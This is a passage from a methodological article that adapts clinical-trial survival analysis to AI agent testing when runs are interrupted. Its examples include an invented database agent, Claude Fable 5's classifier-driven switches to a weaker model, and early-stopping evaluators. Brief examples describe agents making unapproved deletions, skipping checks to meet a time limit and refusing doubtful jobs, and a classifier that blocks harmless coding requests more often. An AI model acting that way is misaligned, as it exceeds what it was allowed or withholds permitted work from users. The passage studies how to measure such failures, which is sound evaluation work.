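A tester can sometimes create the hypothetical scenario as well. ICH asks researchers to describe it precisely, because "if the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that none is available or that the patient doesn't need any. "If the run had not timed out" is just as vague, since it could mean a longer limit, a faster server or an agent that wastes less time. The tester can provide a longer limit, as Buchanan and colleagues did, and perhaps a faster server, but making the agent waste less time would change the agent being tested.

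However, ICH warns that a trial becomes less representative if researchers prevent events that would normally happen in practice. A tester who removes every limit and answers every question the agent asks will see fewer early endings, but the results may not apply to users who have a ten-minute limit and aren't there to answer.

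## What if everything after the interruption is counted?

When an agent's run breaks off, the user often continues the job, perhaps by restarting the agent, clearing its context (the text it has in view), answering its question or handing the work to another model. Under the treatment-policy strategy, the tester keeps counting steps after the interruption and records the first failure whenever it comes. If the database agent times out after step 9, restarts and makes an unapproved deletion at the fifth step of its second attempt, its time to failure is 14 steps.

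Fang and Jin illustrate the rule with an imaginary cancer patient who stops treatment in month 4 and dies in month 7. The analysis records a death in month 7, just as it would if the patient had stayed on the drug. For an agent, the result describes the whole deployed system, including the rules for what happens after an interruption. If a second model takes over and makes the unapproved deletion, that counts as the system's failure.

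### Restarting Agent A's stopped runs

In the invented example, 440 of Agent A's 2,000 runs ended early, 400 of them after step 10 and 40 after step 20. Suppose the deployed system restarts each one with an empty context, and the restarted runs then fail at a rate of 10% per period, like steady runs. That rate is plausible if the trouble came from something that went wrong during the run, such as a misread file, but less plausible if the task itself was hard.

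The 400 runs have two periods left, so 400 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 324 of them reach step 30. The 40 runs have one period left, so 36 do. Another 734 runs get there without an interruption:

S(30) = (734 + 324 + 36)/2,000 = 1,094/2,000 = 0.547

The result changes if the system follows a different rule. If a share q of stopped runs gets through each later period without failing, survival to step 30 is (734 + 400q² + 40q)/2,000.

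| What the system does with a stopped run | Failures per period afterwards | Stopped runs that reach step 30 | S(30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resumes it exactly as it was | 50% | 100 + 20 = 120 | 0.427 |
| Hands it to a weaker model | 20% | 256 + 32 = 288 | 0.511 |
| Restarts it with an empty context | 10% | 324 + 36 = 360 | 0.547 |
| Has a person finish it without error | 0% | 400 + 40 = 440 | 0.587 |

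Agent A is the same in every row. The first row matches the true curve without early endings, because resuming a run in its old state is equivalent to never having stopped it. When runs restart with an empty context instead, 240 fewer of them fail.

### Observation after the interruption

If the tester censors each run at the interruption, Kaplan–Meier gives 0.539 whichever rule the system follows, because the logs up to that point are identical. This is close to 0.547 only because the restarted runs happen to fail at 10%, near the 14% and 10.5% failure rates that the estimator in effect assigns to the stopped runs. If the system resumed its runs instead, publishing 0.539 as the reliability "as deployed" would overstate it by 11 points. A tester who doesn't observe what happens after the interruption knows only that the answer lies between 0.367, if every stopped run later fails, and 0.587,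 if none does.

The test also has to handle stopped runs as the deployed system would. Grabowski reports in *A lesson about retries, hidden in the DeepSeek-V4 paper* that the Chinese developer DeepSeek warns against regenerating interrupted responses from scratch, because short responses are more likely to escape interruption. The same applies to agents. Suppose half of an agent's attempts would take 10 steps and half would take 30, with a 2% chance of an outage at each step. About 82% of the short attempts and 55% of the long ones finish without interruption. If the tester starts every interrupted attempt afresh, only 40% of the attempts that finish are long. Long attempts offer more chances to fail, so the agent will look safer than it would in a system that resumes its runs.

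Software bugs can have a similar effect. *Handling Errors*, part of the manual for UK AISI's testing tool Inspect, gives the example of a bug that only certain inputs trigger. If the tester retries after each error, the agent gets more chances to succeed on those inputs. The manual advises checking whether retried samples have different results from the rest. If the deployed system retries in the same way, the extra attempts belong in the measurement.

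A restart in a test can also erase damage that would persist in real use. If the tester gives the second attempt a fresh copy of the database, half-finished edits from the first attempt disappear, while a company's live database would still contain them.

Sometimes there is nothing to observe after the interruption. Suppose the database agent submits its work at step 12 and the system shuts it down. The treatment-policy strategy requires knowing whether an unapproved deletion follows by step 20, but the agent takes no more steps. The tester could count the run as free of failure at step 20, but that would be the while-running strategy, which gives 0.587 for Agent A. If users normally send the agent back to correct its submission, however, the tester can include those requests in the test and keep counting.

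### Treatment switching in cancer trials

In some cancer trials, patients who start on the standard treatment later switch to the new drug. A treatment-policy analysis still counts their deaths in the group where they started. This makes the standard treatment look better, because some of its patients benefit from the new drug.

Bratton, Guillard and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Intercurrent Events on Power and Sample Size*, derive a formula that shows the size of this effect. Let λ be the death rate before the switch, λ* the death rate after it, and κ the rate at which patients switch. The share still alive at time t is

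S(t) = [(λ − λ*)e^(−(λ + κ)t) + κe^(−λ*t)]/(λ − λ* + κ)

Suppose the death rate is 4% a month on the standard treatment and 2% on the new drug. If nobody switches, 38% of patients on the standard treatment are alive after 24 months, compared with 62% on the new drug. If patients on the standard treatment switch to the new drug at a rate of 5% a month and then have its death rate, 47% of those who started on the standard treatment are alive at that point. The new drug's advantage shrinks from 24 points to 14.

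The smaller difference applies where patients can get the new drug later, and the larger one where they can't.

Switching also makes the hazard ratio change over time. In this example, the standard group's death rate starts at twice the new-drug group's rate and falls towards it as more patients switch. Bratton and colleagues point out that Cox regression then gives an average of the changing ratios. Their formula assumes that, before the switch, a patient's risk of dying is unrelated to their chance of switching. This assumption fails for Agent A and often for real patients.

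### Claude Fable 5 and its substitutes

A commercial AI model now has a form of treatment switching. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for the public. Fable 5 has classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. According to the launch announcement, when a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead and the user is notified. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no such switch.

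The switch can happen mid-job. LatchBio, a biology software company, tested the later Fable 5.1 and found that on most of its benchmarks, most refusals came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median case, the model had already run four commands. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a conversation in the company's apps stays with Opus after a switch until the user changes it back.

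Anthropic's system card, the technical report that accompanied the release, includes Terminal-Bench scores that count the work Opus 4.8 did after a switch. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, and Opus took over for the rest of the run in 20.9% of trials. Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but didn't switch to Opus, scored 88.0%. Opus 4.8 alone scored 82.7%.

If Fable and Mythos did equally well in the trials without a switch, the switches must have lowered Fable's score by about 18 points in the trials where they occurred (3.7/0.209). Yet Opus is only 5.3 points behind Mythos overall. Mythos may have an unusually large lead on the flagged tasks, or Opus may do worse when it takes over a half-finished job. Chance could also explain part of the gap.

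Terminal-Bench scores are success rates rather than survival curves, but outside evaluators had to make the same choice about what to count. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (DeepLearning.AI, 2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis included the substitute's answers in its scores. Another company, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Vals AI also published both sets for Fable 5.1, with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as substitutes (*Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026).

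| Test | Model | Substitute's work counted | Switched tasks counted as failures | Share of successes that involved a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Fable 5 | 93.18% | 55.56% | 40% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Fable 5.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% | 7% |
| SRE Bench (keeping online services running) | Fable 5.1 | 22.90% | 10.69% | 53% |

The first column of scores follows the treatment-policy strategy. On SRE Bench, 195 of the 262 tasks involved a substitute and, judging from the percentages, 32 of those succeeded. Fable 5.1 achieved only 28 of the 60 successes without a substitute. Across all the tests in the Vals Index, the choice of strategy makes little difference, because Fable 5's score falls only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

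An evaluator needs a record of each switch to separate the two models' work. DeepLearning.AI notes that Claude Code put this record in a separate log event rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search for it. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes how Inspect records which model produced each response.

Developers who use the model through the API get no answer to a flagged request unless they have turned on the substitute. Without a substitute, an agent in Inspect normally stops unless the tester has allowed retries, and the run typically scores zero, just like a failure at the task. The treatment-policy strategy then has nothing to count after the refusal, even though the same request in Anthropic's app would have continued with Opus. App users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation until they edit the request or choose another model.

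Anthropic has changed the rules several times. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it suspended Fable 5 on June 12 because of US export controls and restored it on July 1. The restored version had an additional cybersecurity classifier, which flagged harmless coding requests more often. In *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, the evaluation company Mercor reports that the model's score on its software engineering test fell by about 10 points, to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss was in debugging from the records of running software, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score on Mercor's test of professional office work barely changed, from 43.6% to 43.3%.

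Mercor didn't test the restored model without the new classifier, so the comparison can't prove that the classifier caused the whole drop. But the pattern fits a rule that sends more debugging work to Opus. Anthropic later changed the substitute too, and now sends flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5. Measuring "Fable 5 with its substitute" in June would therefore have meant measuring a different system than in September.

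### Should the model get credit for its rescue?

Customers who use the system under the tested rules will get the treatment-policy result. The tester doesn't need to guess how a stopped run would have continued. The strategy also counts the consequences of interruptions that the agent causes. Rufibach gives this as the reason for using it in trials, because any effect an event has on the outcome appears in the result. For example, an agent that keeps crashing its sandbox will score worse if each crash leaves the database half-edited.

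But the strategy can also reward an agent for getting into trouble. Agent A's survival to step 30 is 42.7% without restarts and 54.7% with them. It would be 56.7% if a monitor stopped all 500 struggling runs still going after step 10 and the system restarted them. A system that restarted its agent every few steps might hardly ever fail, but it would never finish a long job. The survival curve doesn't show the 4,800 steps of work that Agent A's 440 restarts discard.

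Comparisons between laboratories have the same problem. If two laboratories sold Agent A, and one restarted stopped runs while the other resumed them, their figures would be 0.547 and 0.427 respectively. The 12-point difference would matter to customers who bought the complete systems, but not to someone who wanted to use the model in their own software. A tester could compare the models fairly by applying one restart rule to both, but the result might not describe either laboratory's product.

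Rufibach warns against ignoring intercurrent events indiscriminately. If researchers accept whatever happens to a patient, planned or not, they can't say what treatment the result describes, and its causal meaning is unclear. Rufibach therefore recommends that the protocol name each event the analysis will ignore, and that researchers record these events systematically. For the database agent, the protocol might allow three restarts and answers from a person within an hour. If an engineer repaired the database by hand during a run, that would fall outside the protocol, so the tester couldn't simply count the rest of the run as the agent's. For Fable 5, the protocol would have to name the substitute model, the setting for automatic switching and the dates of the runs, because Anthropic can change the classifiers without changing the model's name.

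## How long would runs have lasted without the interruption?

Someone who plans to use Agent A's model in their own software gains little from a figure that depends on another company's restart rule, and may prefer to know how the agent would do if nothing interrupted it. The hypothetical strategy therefore targets the share of runs that would still be free of failure at each step if the interruption had not happened. For Agent A, that share is 0.427 at step 30. We can calculate this because the invented example includes how the stopped runs would have continued. A real log doesn't include that, so the tester has to describe the scenario without the interruption and then find evidence about it.

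### Describing the world without the interruption

For a run that timed out, the question becomes clear once the tester names another limit, such as sixty minutes instead of ten. If the agent quit, the tester has to specify what would happen instead of quitting. For example, a person might tell the database agent to skip a doubtful record and continue. Removing the command the agent uses to give up is not specific enough, because the agent might then ask a person for help, reread the same records until time runs out, or delete the doubtful records without asking. In the last case, removing the command causes failures that quitting would have prevented.

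The same problem comes up in the diabetes trial used as an example in *Dealing with multiple intercurrent events using hypothetical and treatment policy strategies simultaneously* (Olarte Parra, Daniel and Bartlett, 2025). Some patients received insulin as rescue medication, and some stopped taking the trial drug. A trial without rescue insulin is easy to imagine, because the doctors don't offer it, but it is harder to define a trial in which patients who would have stopped the drug are "somehow" made to continue. A patient who continues because the side effects are milder may fare differently from one who continues under pressure.

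Removing one event can also make another more common. Olarte Parra and colleagues expect more patients to stop the drug if no insulin is available, because the drug isn't working for some of them. Similarly, an agent that can no longer time out may quit later or run out of tokens, and the tester has to say whether those endings still count. Olarte Parra and colleagues show that even an imaginary trial couldn't have patients go without insulin yet stop the drug exactly when they would have with insulin available, because this combines two incompatible worlds. The equivalent for agents is to assume that no run times out, yet each quits exactly where it would have quit with the time limit in place.

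An agent that knows its time limit may also change how it works to fit that limit. With ten minutes, the database agent may skip a check to finish in time, and with sixty it might work differently from the first step. Estimates of the hypothetical curve usually assume consistency, which means that a run without an interruption went just as it would have gone if interruptions were impossible. In the diabetes trial, this means that a patient who didn't get insulin would have had the same result if insulin had been unavailable. If an agent hurries to meet a ten-minute limit, the assumption is false even for runs that finish in eight minutes. No statistical correction can show how those runs would have gone with a sixty-minute limit, so the tester has to test the agent again with the longer limit.

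Siegel and colleagues think the hypothetical strategy is best justified for events that happen only because of the trial. In CheckMate-037, 23% of patients assigned to the comparison group never received their assigned treatment, compared with 1% of those assigned to the new drug. In ordinary care, patients wouldn't normally begin treatment for a serious cancer and immediately drop it. For an agent, the equivalent might be a crash of the tester's equipment or a time limit that users won't have.

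By contrast, it makes little sense to ask how much longer the database agent would have run without failing if it had not finished the job. It had removed every duplicate, so the tester would have to invent more to keep it running.

### Ordinary censoring and the judgement of whoever stops the run

The simplest way to estimate the hypothetical curve is to censor each run at the interruption and use the Kaplan–Meier estimator. This works only if the interruption is non-informative. Agent A's interruptions are informative, so the method gives 0.539 instead of 0.427.

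Cancer trials face a problem much like that of a monitor that stops agents. A patient's own doctor reads each new scan, and a central panel often rereads the scans later. When the doctor decides that the tumour has grown, the scans stop. If the panel disagrees, it has no later scans to check, so the analysis censors the patient just when a doctor thought the disease was getting worse. Likewise, if a monitor stops the database agent because a forbidden deletion seems close, a grader who finds no such deletion in the log would censor the run just when the agent may have been about to fail.

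The evidence on how much this matters in medicine is mixed. Siegel and colleagues cite a 2010 paper with a model in which the doctor's decision biases the results, and a 2013 review of many trials which concluded that central review adds variation but no bias. The 2013 review is only partly reassuring for agents, because a trial compares two groups and similar errors in both can cancel. A survival curve for a single agent has no second group, so its errors can't cancel in this way.

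### Weighting the runs that continued

If the log shows which runs were likely to end early, similar runs that continued can represent those that didn't. After step 10, a random 80% of Agent A's surviving struggling runs end early, so each struggling run that continues can count as five. This method, called inverse-probability weighting, weights each run by one divided by its probability of having continued so far. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (2026) traces the method's use for censored data to papers by Robins and colleagues from 1995 and 2000.

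A struggling run has a one-in-five chance of continuing after step 10 and another one-in-five chance after step 20. Its weight is therefore 5 in period 2 and 25 in period 3. Steady runs never end early, so they keep a weight of 1.

| Period | Steady runs at risk | Struggling runs at risk, weighted | Weighted total | Weighted failures | Weighted hazard | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 | 2,000 | 100 + 500 = 600 | 0.300 | 0.700 |
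| 2 | 900 | 100 × 5 = 500 | 1,400 | 90 + 50 × 5 = 340 | 0.243 | 0.530 |
| 3 | 810 | 10 × 25 = 250 | 1,060 | 81 + 5 × 25 = 206 | 0.194 | 0.427 |

The survival column matches the true curve in every period. We can also check the last figure directly. Of the 734 runs that reach step 30 without failing, 729 are steady and 5 are struggling, and 729 + 5 × 25 = 854, which is the number of runs that would have reached step 30 if none had ended early.

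To see why the method works, let X be what the log records about a run, such as the warning sign. As before, T is the step of the first failure and C is the last step at which the tester would observe the run if it didn't fail. The probability that a run with record X continues long enough for the tester to observe step t is

G(t | X) = P(C ≥ t | X)

Among runs with the same record, suppose that stopping has nothing to do with when they would fail. The share that the tester sees get past step t without failing is then P(T > t | X) × G(t | X). Giving each of these runs a weight of 1/G(t | X) cancels the second factor:

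P(T > t | X) × G(t | X) × 1/G(t | X) = P(T > t | X)

Averaging the result over all kinds of runs gives P(T > t), the survival curve without early endings.

Agent A's warning sign is there from the start, but a real agent may get into trouble at step 12. The tester then has to update the probability as the run goes on. If p₁ is the chance of continuing after the first step, p₂ the chance after the second, and so on, each given the log up to that point, the weight after step t is

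1/(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_t)

*Hypothetical estimands in clinical trials* (Olarte Parra, Daniel and Bartlett, 2021) gives the corresponding formula for patients whose treatment can change at several visits. It also describes an alternative, the G-formula, which models what happens to each kind of patient and then averages over the kinds. For Agent A, we calculate survival to step 30 separately for steady runs (0.9³ = 0.729) and struggling runs (0.5³ = 0.125). Half the runs are of each kind, so the average is again 0.427.

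Many trial statisticians instead delete the measurements taken after an intercurrent event and fill the gaps with a model for missing data. Olarte Parra and colleagues prove that each of the missing-data methods they consider gives exactly the same estimate as some causal method. A tester who fills in the missing steps therefore still relies on the assumptions behind the causal methods.

### What the log has to contain

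Weighting requires the log to record everything that affects both stopping and failing. If a user stops the agent because of a meeting, the tester can leave the meeting out, since it has no effect on whether the agent would have deleted the wrong record. But if the user stops the agent after noticing that it has opened the wrong table, the log has to show that it opened that table. In the diabetes trial, Olarte Parra and colleagues include the test results and symptoms that doctors could use to decide on rescue insulin. For an agent, the list might include the task, error messages, repeated commands, the pace of the run and anything a monitor used to decide whether to stop it.

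Suppose Agent A's log has no warning sign. After period 1, the tester sees that 1,000 of the 1,400 surviving runs continue, and gives each of them a weight of 1.4. The weighted hazard in period 2 is then

(140 × 1.4)/(1,000 × 1.4) = 0.14

The weights cancel, so the correction has no effect. The same happens in period 3, where every run has a weight of about 1.47, and the final estimate is 0.539, the same as the Kaplan–Meier estimate. The weights are small only because the tester can't see which runs were likely to stop, so their small size isn't reassuring.

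An incomplete record of the warning sign corrects only part of the error. Suppose the log records the sign for a random 80% of the struggling runs and for none of the steady ones, so the other struggling runs look steady. Weighting each visible group by its own rate of continuing then gives an estimate of 0.451 at step 30. This removes about four fifths of the error, but the tester could not tell that a fifth remained.

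Siegel and colleagues report that critics object to such methods in cancer trials because the methods assume no unmeasured common causes. Siegel and colleagues accept that the answers may be unreliable, but point out that the methods at least address a question doctors care about. For agents, the objection is stronger when a person stops the run, because the person may act on something that never appears in the log, whereas an automatic monitor can save every input to its decision.

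The method also requires every kind of run to have some chance of continuing, a condition called positivity. *Conformal prediction for censored life history data* (2026) states that the probability of remaining under observation, given the recorded information, must stay above a fixed positive number. If all 500 surviving struggling runs were interrupted after step 10, Kaplan–Meier would give 0.567 at step 30. Weighting couldn't correct that estimate, even with a perfect record of the warning sign, because the required weight would be 1/0, with no struggling runs left to represent the interrupted ones.

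Ordinary time limits often break this condition. If slow runs take six minutes per step, a 60-minute limit ends all of them at step 10. Even if the tester records the pace perfectly, the log has no data on slow runs after that step, so the tester has to assume that they would keep failing at the rate seen before. A better test would give a randomly chosen tenth of the runs 180 minutes, enough for even the slow ones to reach step 30. Each slow run with the longer limit would count as ten after step 10. The agent shouldn't know which limit it has, because that might change how it works.

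Even when every kind of run has some chance of continuing, the estimate is unstable if that chance is small for one kind. In period 3, the ten remaining struggling runs represent 250. Five of them fail in the example, but if seven failed by chance, the estimate at step 30 would be 0.402, and if three failed, it would be 0.452. Starting with 2,000 runs does little to help if the final estimate depends on ten of them. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* proves that its weighted estimates become unstable under heavy censoring for this reason.

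### Resuming stopped runs

Testers who save the agent's context and the state of its sandbox when a run stops can continue the run from there.

They don't have to resume every run. Suppose a tester randomly picks 40 of the 400 Agent A runs that ended after step 10, and 4 of the 40 that ended after step 20, and resumes them until they fail or reach step 30. On average, 10 of the first group and 2 of the second will reach step 30 without failing. Each resumed run represents ten stopped ones, so the estimate is

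(734 + 10 × 10 + 2 × 10)/2,000 = 854/2,000 = 0.427

The tester doesn't need the warning sign, because picking the runs to resume at random gives every resumed run a weight of 10. Chance differences in which runs the tester picks and how they turn out would typically move the estimate by about 1.5 points, much less than the Kaplan–Meier estimate's 11-point error.

An agent can also behave differently each time it continues from the same point, so Raghu and colleagues continued each of their 100 stopped HotpotQA runs up to ten times. The average success rate was 24% (95% interval 15% to 33%). Most of the runs never succeeded, but 23% succeeded in more than half of their continuations. A correction that gave every stopped run the same 24% chance of success would therefore match the average but be wrong for most individual runs.

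The runs had about nine usable continuations each. A run with a 28% chance of success on each continuation would still fail all nine about 5% of the time, so nine failures don't prove that a run had no chance of success. A tester who wants only an average, such as a point on the survival curve, gets a better estimate by resuming many different runs once each than by resuming a few runs many times.

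Continuations can also end early. Raghu and colleagues dropped 13 of the 100 runs because fewer than five continuations of each gave a usable result. The average chance of success over all 100 runs would be 21% if those 13 had no chance of success and 34% if they were certain to succeed.

Continuing a seven-step question-answering run ten times is cheap, but continuing an hours-long coding run ten times could cost more than the original test. For such cases, Raghu and colleagues suggest resuming a sample of the stopped runs, training a model on the results, and using it to predict how the rest would have ended. If the sample is random, the tester can also use its results to check the predictions.

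The environment may have changed as well. A saved sandbox restores the agent's files, but not an expired login, an old version of a website or a record that a colleague has since edited. The model may also have changed or disappeared. A Claude Fable 5 run that stopped just before the model's suspension in June could not have continued under the same conditions in July. Raghu and colleagues used Gemma 4, an open model that a tester can keep and run unchanged.

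Resuming a run also doesn't show what the agent would have done with a larger budget from the start. If an agent skipped its checks to meet a ten-minute limit, it resumes from unchecked work when the tester gives it another fifty minutes. The resumed run shows what happens if someone unexpectedly extends the limit.

### Choosing by lot which runs to follow

A tester can also plan the stopping in advance, so that the probabilities needed for weighting are known. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues do this in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025). They count how many responses a model gives to the same prompt before the first unsafe one, a measure that resembles Topol's count of attempts. If the chance of an unsafe response is one in a million, no realistic budget will produce one for every prompt.

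Their method predicts a number of responses for each prompt, then adjusts the predictions so that, for about 90% of new prompts, the first unsafe response comes no earlier than predicted. The adjustment requires knowing how often the predictions are too high, so they choose prompts at random to test. The model answers each chosen prompt until it gives an unsafe response or reaches the maximum number of responses set for that prompt. It doesn't answer the other prompts. If a prompt had probability π of being chosen, they weight its result by 1/π.

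The researchers set the probabilities to keep the average weight as low as the budget allows. π is then inversely proportional to the square root of the prompt's maximum number of responses, up to a limit of 1. Suppose 100 prompts need up to 25 responses each and another 100 need up to 400. Following them all could take 42,500 responses. With a budget of 10,000, the method follows each short prompt with probability 0.8 and each long one with probability 0.2, so the weights are 1.25 and 5. Capping any prompt's maximum keeps a few very long ones from getting enormous weights.

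Davidov and colleagues tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 99,442 sentences. They gave the first half of each sentence to a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, and generated about 30 million completions. The unadjusted predictions were too cautious. Setting each prompt's budget at random, without regard to the prompt, gave unreliable results when the total budget was small. With the optimised lottery, the predictions held for close to 90% of prompts at every budget they tried.

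The researchers relied on an automatic classifier to identify toxic completions and assumed its labels were correct, which they acknowledge is a limitation. As in Topol's study, even rare false alarms would add up, here over hundreds of responses to a prompt.

Davidov and colleagues also warn against changing a prompt's budget in response to the model's answers. If the tester allowed extra attempts whenever the early answers looked nearly unsafe, the stopping point would depend on how close the model was to failing, and weights based on the prompt alone would be wrong.

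*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) shows how a tester can respond to events during a run and still know the probability of each intervention. At certain points in the run, the software records everything so far and then decides at random whether to intervene. The probability of intervening can depend on the record, but it must never be 0 or 1. In one experiment, on the customer-service test τ-bench Retail, the intervention was a review of the agent's next tool call. At each decision point, the probability of a review was one half, so the researchers didn't have to guess why some calls were reviewed and others weren't. They also didn't need to save and replay any runs.

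The same design could show how long an agent would last if nobody ever intervened, but intervening with probability one half is a poor choice for this purpose. With ten decision points, only one run in 1,024 would get through all of them without an intervention, and its weight would be 1,024. If the chance of intervening were 10% at each point, 35% of runs would get through, each with a weight of 2.9. To estimate effects without later interventions, Sawarni and colleagues instead use a statistical model of how much each intervention changes the final result. This makes better use of the data, but the answer depends on whether the model is right.

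### Stopping runs whose result looks certain

Testers also stop runs early to save money. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that running a leading model once through the 500 software bugs of SWE-bench Verified costs $715 to $935, depending on the model. Much of this money pays for steps that no longer affect the result. In one 45-step run, the agent made its only change to the program, a correct one, at step 23 and spent the remaining 22 steps mostly on further tests.

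EarlyEval reads the log after each step and uses two classifiers, one to predict success and one to predict failure, both trained on other agents' runs on the same benchmark. When either classifier's confidence reaches a set threshold, EarlyEval stops the run and records the prediction as the result. With a threshold of 95% on SWE-bench Verified, it stopped 35% of runs, predicted 95% of those correctly and saved 26% of all steps. The agents' success rates changed by an average of 1.1 percentage points. With a threshold of 75%, it saved 63% of the steps, but the average change rose to 4.1 points.

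The wrong predictions don't always cancel out. On Terminal-Bench, where the success classifier was less reliable, Shi and colleagues ranked the agents using only the failure classifier, so every mistake counted a success as a failure. When the classifiers were trained without runs by the model being tested, the 37 agents' scores fell by 2.0 points on average, and the score of one built on Claude Opus 4.5 fell by 4.6. The researchers recommend EarlyEval for comparing versions of an agent during development, and full runs for published scores.

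Inverse-probability weighting can't repair these results because EarlyEval stops every run that crosses the threshold, so no similar runs continue that could represent the stopped ones. There are no hidden common causes, since the log contains everything that led EarlyEval to stop a run. For the stopped runs, EarlyEval uses predictions learned from other agents, which may be wrong for a new agent that recovers from mistakes more often.

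This kind of stopping creates another problem for a time-to-failure test, because the agent could have done something forbidden in any of the 22 steps after the correct fix, even if those steps didn't affect whether it solved the bug. A classifier that predicts the final result can't show whether it did. *DynSTEER* (2026) criticises EarlyEval's classifiers as black boxes that can't explain why an agent failed, and proposes a system that reviews each stage of a run. That system also stops runs early, and a better explanation of why it stopped a run doesn't show what the agent would have done next.

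The tester could instead let a randomly chosen tenth of the runs continue after they cross the threshold, and count each of them as ten. On SWE-bench Verified, this would save 23% of all steps instead of 26%. The tester would also learn how often the predictions were wrong and whether the agent did anything forbidden later in those runs. But for a single agent with 500 tasks, only about 17 runs would continue. A success rate corrected with them would typically be off by about 1.8 points, more than the 1.1 points that the correction is meant to remove. Averaged over the 16 agents in the study, the error would fall to about 0.4 points, small enough to show whether the classifiers are too harsh or too generous overall.

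## What if an early ending counts as a failure, or as an outcome of its own?

A tester who can't resume stopped runs can still use all of them by choosing a question they can answer from the log. The composite strategy counts an early ending as a failure. The while-running strategy counts it as a separate outcome, after which the agent can no longer fail. As Deng and colleagues note, both strategies use only the first event in each run, so the tester has to record when that event happened and whether it was a failure or an early ending.

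### Failure or early ending, whichever comes first

After step 10, 1,000 of Agent A's 2,000 runs have neither failed nor ended early. That number falls to 820 after step 20 and 734 after step 30, so event-free survival at these steps is 0.50, 0.41 and 0.367.

The last figure is 6 points below the 0.427 that Agent A would reach without early endings. The composite strategy counts all 440 runs that ended early as failures, including the 120 that would have reached step 30 if they had continued.

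Progression-free survival in cancer trials is a composite of this kind. Fang and Jin recommend the composite strategy for events that one can regard as "another mode of failure". Suppose someone leaves the database agent to work overnight and needs clean records by morning. An agent that stalls at step 12 is useless to this person, so the tester can reasonably count the stall as a failure.

The composite strategy is misleading when one kind of event is much worse than the other. Suppose two agents each do 100 runs. One makes 2 unapproved deletions and refuses 18 doubtful jobs, while the other makes 18 unapproved deletions and refuses 2 doubtful jobs. Both have an event-free survival of 0.80. The FDA's edition of the ICH addendum advises that the score for an intercurrent event reflect how little the patient benefited, so a death may count differently from stopping a drug because of side effects.

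A composite can also use a scale instead of two categories. In a trial of physical functioning, for example, patients who die can receive a score that reflects their inability to function. A tester could likewise assign ten penalty points for an unapproved deletion and one for a refusal, which would give the two agents totals of 38 and 182. The size of the gap depends on the weights the tester chooses.

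A smaller budget also makes a model look worse under the composite strategy. Suppose the tester cuts Agent A's token budget, and a third of the 810 steady runs still going after step 20 run out of tokens. Event-free survival to step 30 drops from 0.367 to 0.246, although the agent is no more likely to fail at any step. The number of failures falls from 826 to 799, because 270 runs stop before they can fail in the last ten steps. If customers will have the same budget, 0.246 fairly describes the performance they will get. But if two laboratories test their models with different budgets, the difference in results will partly reflect the budgets.

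### Failures and early endings as separate outcomes

The tester can instead report how many runs ended in each way. By step 30, 826 of Agent A's runs have failed (a share of 0.413), 440 have ended early (0.22) and 734 have done neither (0.367). An early ending is a competing event here, meaning that the failure can no longer happen after it. The cumulative incidence of failure is the share of all runs that have failed by a given step, with competing events left to occur.

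For Agent A, this is simple counting. If some logs break off for unrelated reasons, the tester needs an estimator, and Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004), in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*, show how to calculate one by hand. They begin by treating both kinds of event as the same and calculating event-free survival, E(t), with the Kaplan–Meier method. They then multiply the hazard of failure in each period by the event-free survival at the start of that period, and add up the results:

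F(t) = h(1)E(0) + h(2)E(1) + … + h(t)E(t − 1)

This sum gives 0.413 for Agent A's failures, as before. The same method works for early endings. The chance of ending early is 400/2,000 in the first period and 40/1,000 in the second, so the cumulative incidence of early endings is 0.20 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.22. Statisticians call this method the Aalen–Johansen estimator.

| After step | Failed | Ended early | Neither | One minus Kaplan–Meier |
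|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 |
| 20 | 0.370 | 0.220 | 0.410 | 0.398 |
| 30 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 0.367 | 0.461 |

The shares for "failed", "ended early" and "neither" add up to 1 in every row. Readers can add the first two to get the composite result, but they can't recover the separate shares from the composite. *Understanding competing risks* makes a similar point about medical trials, where a competing-risks analysis considers both the time of the combined endpoint and its type.

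The last column shows the share of failures that a tester would report after censoring the early endings and subtracting the Kaplan–Meier estimate from one. This share is too high because the estimator gives the weight of stopped runs to those that continue, and so adds failures for runs that had already stopped. Estimating the share of early endings the same way, by censoring the failures, gives 0.319. The two estimates add up to 78%, but only 63% of runs had either event.

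According to *Loss to Follow-Up as a Competing Risk in an Observational Study*, one minus Kaplan–Meier overestimates the cumulative incidence whenever there are competing events. This is true even if the early endings are random. Suppose all 2,000 runs were alike and ended early by chance. Then 46.1% would be the correct share of failures in a world without early endings, but only 41.3% of the actual runs would have failed. *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data* (2016) recommends the cumulative incidence for estimating how often an event occurs.

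The error can be larger in drug trials than it is for Agent A. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* (2020) compared methods of estimating how many patients have a given side effect, using data from several companies' trials. On average, one minus Kaplan–Meier was about 1.2 times the Aalen–Johansen estimate, compared with 1.12 times for Agent A. *SAVVY* (2024), the project's later overview, found that the choice of estimator mattered more than the amount of censoring or the number of competing events.

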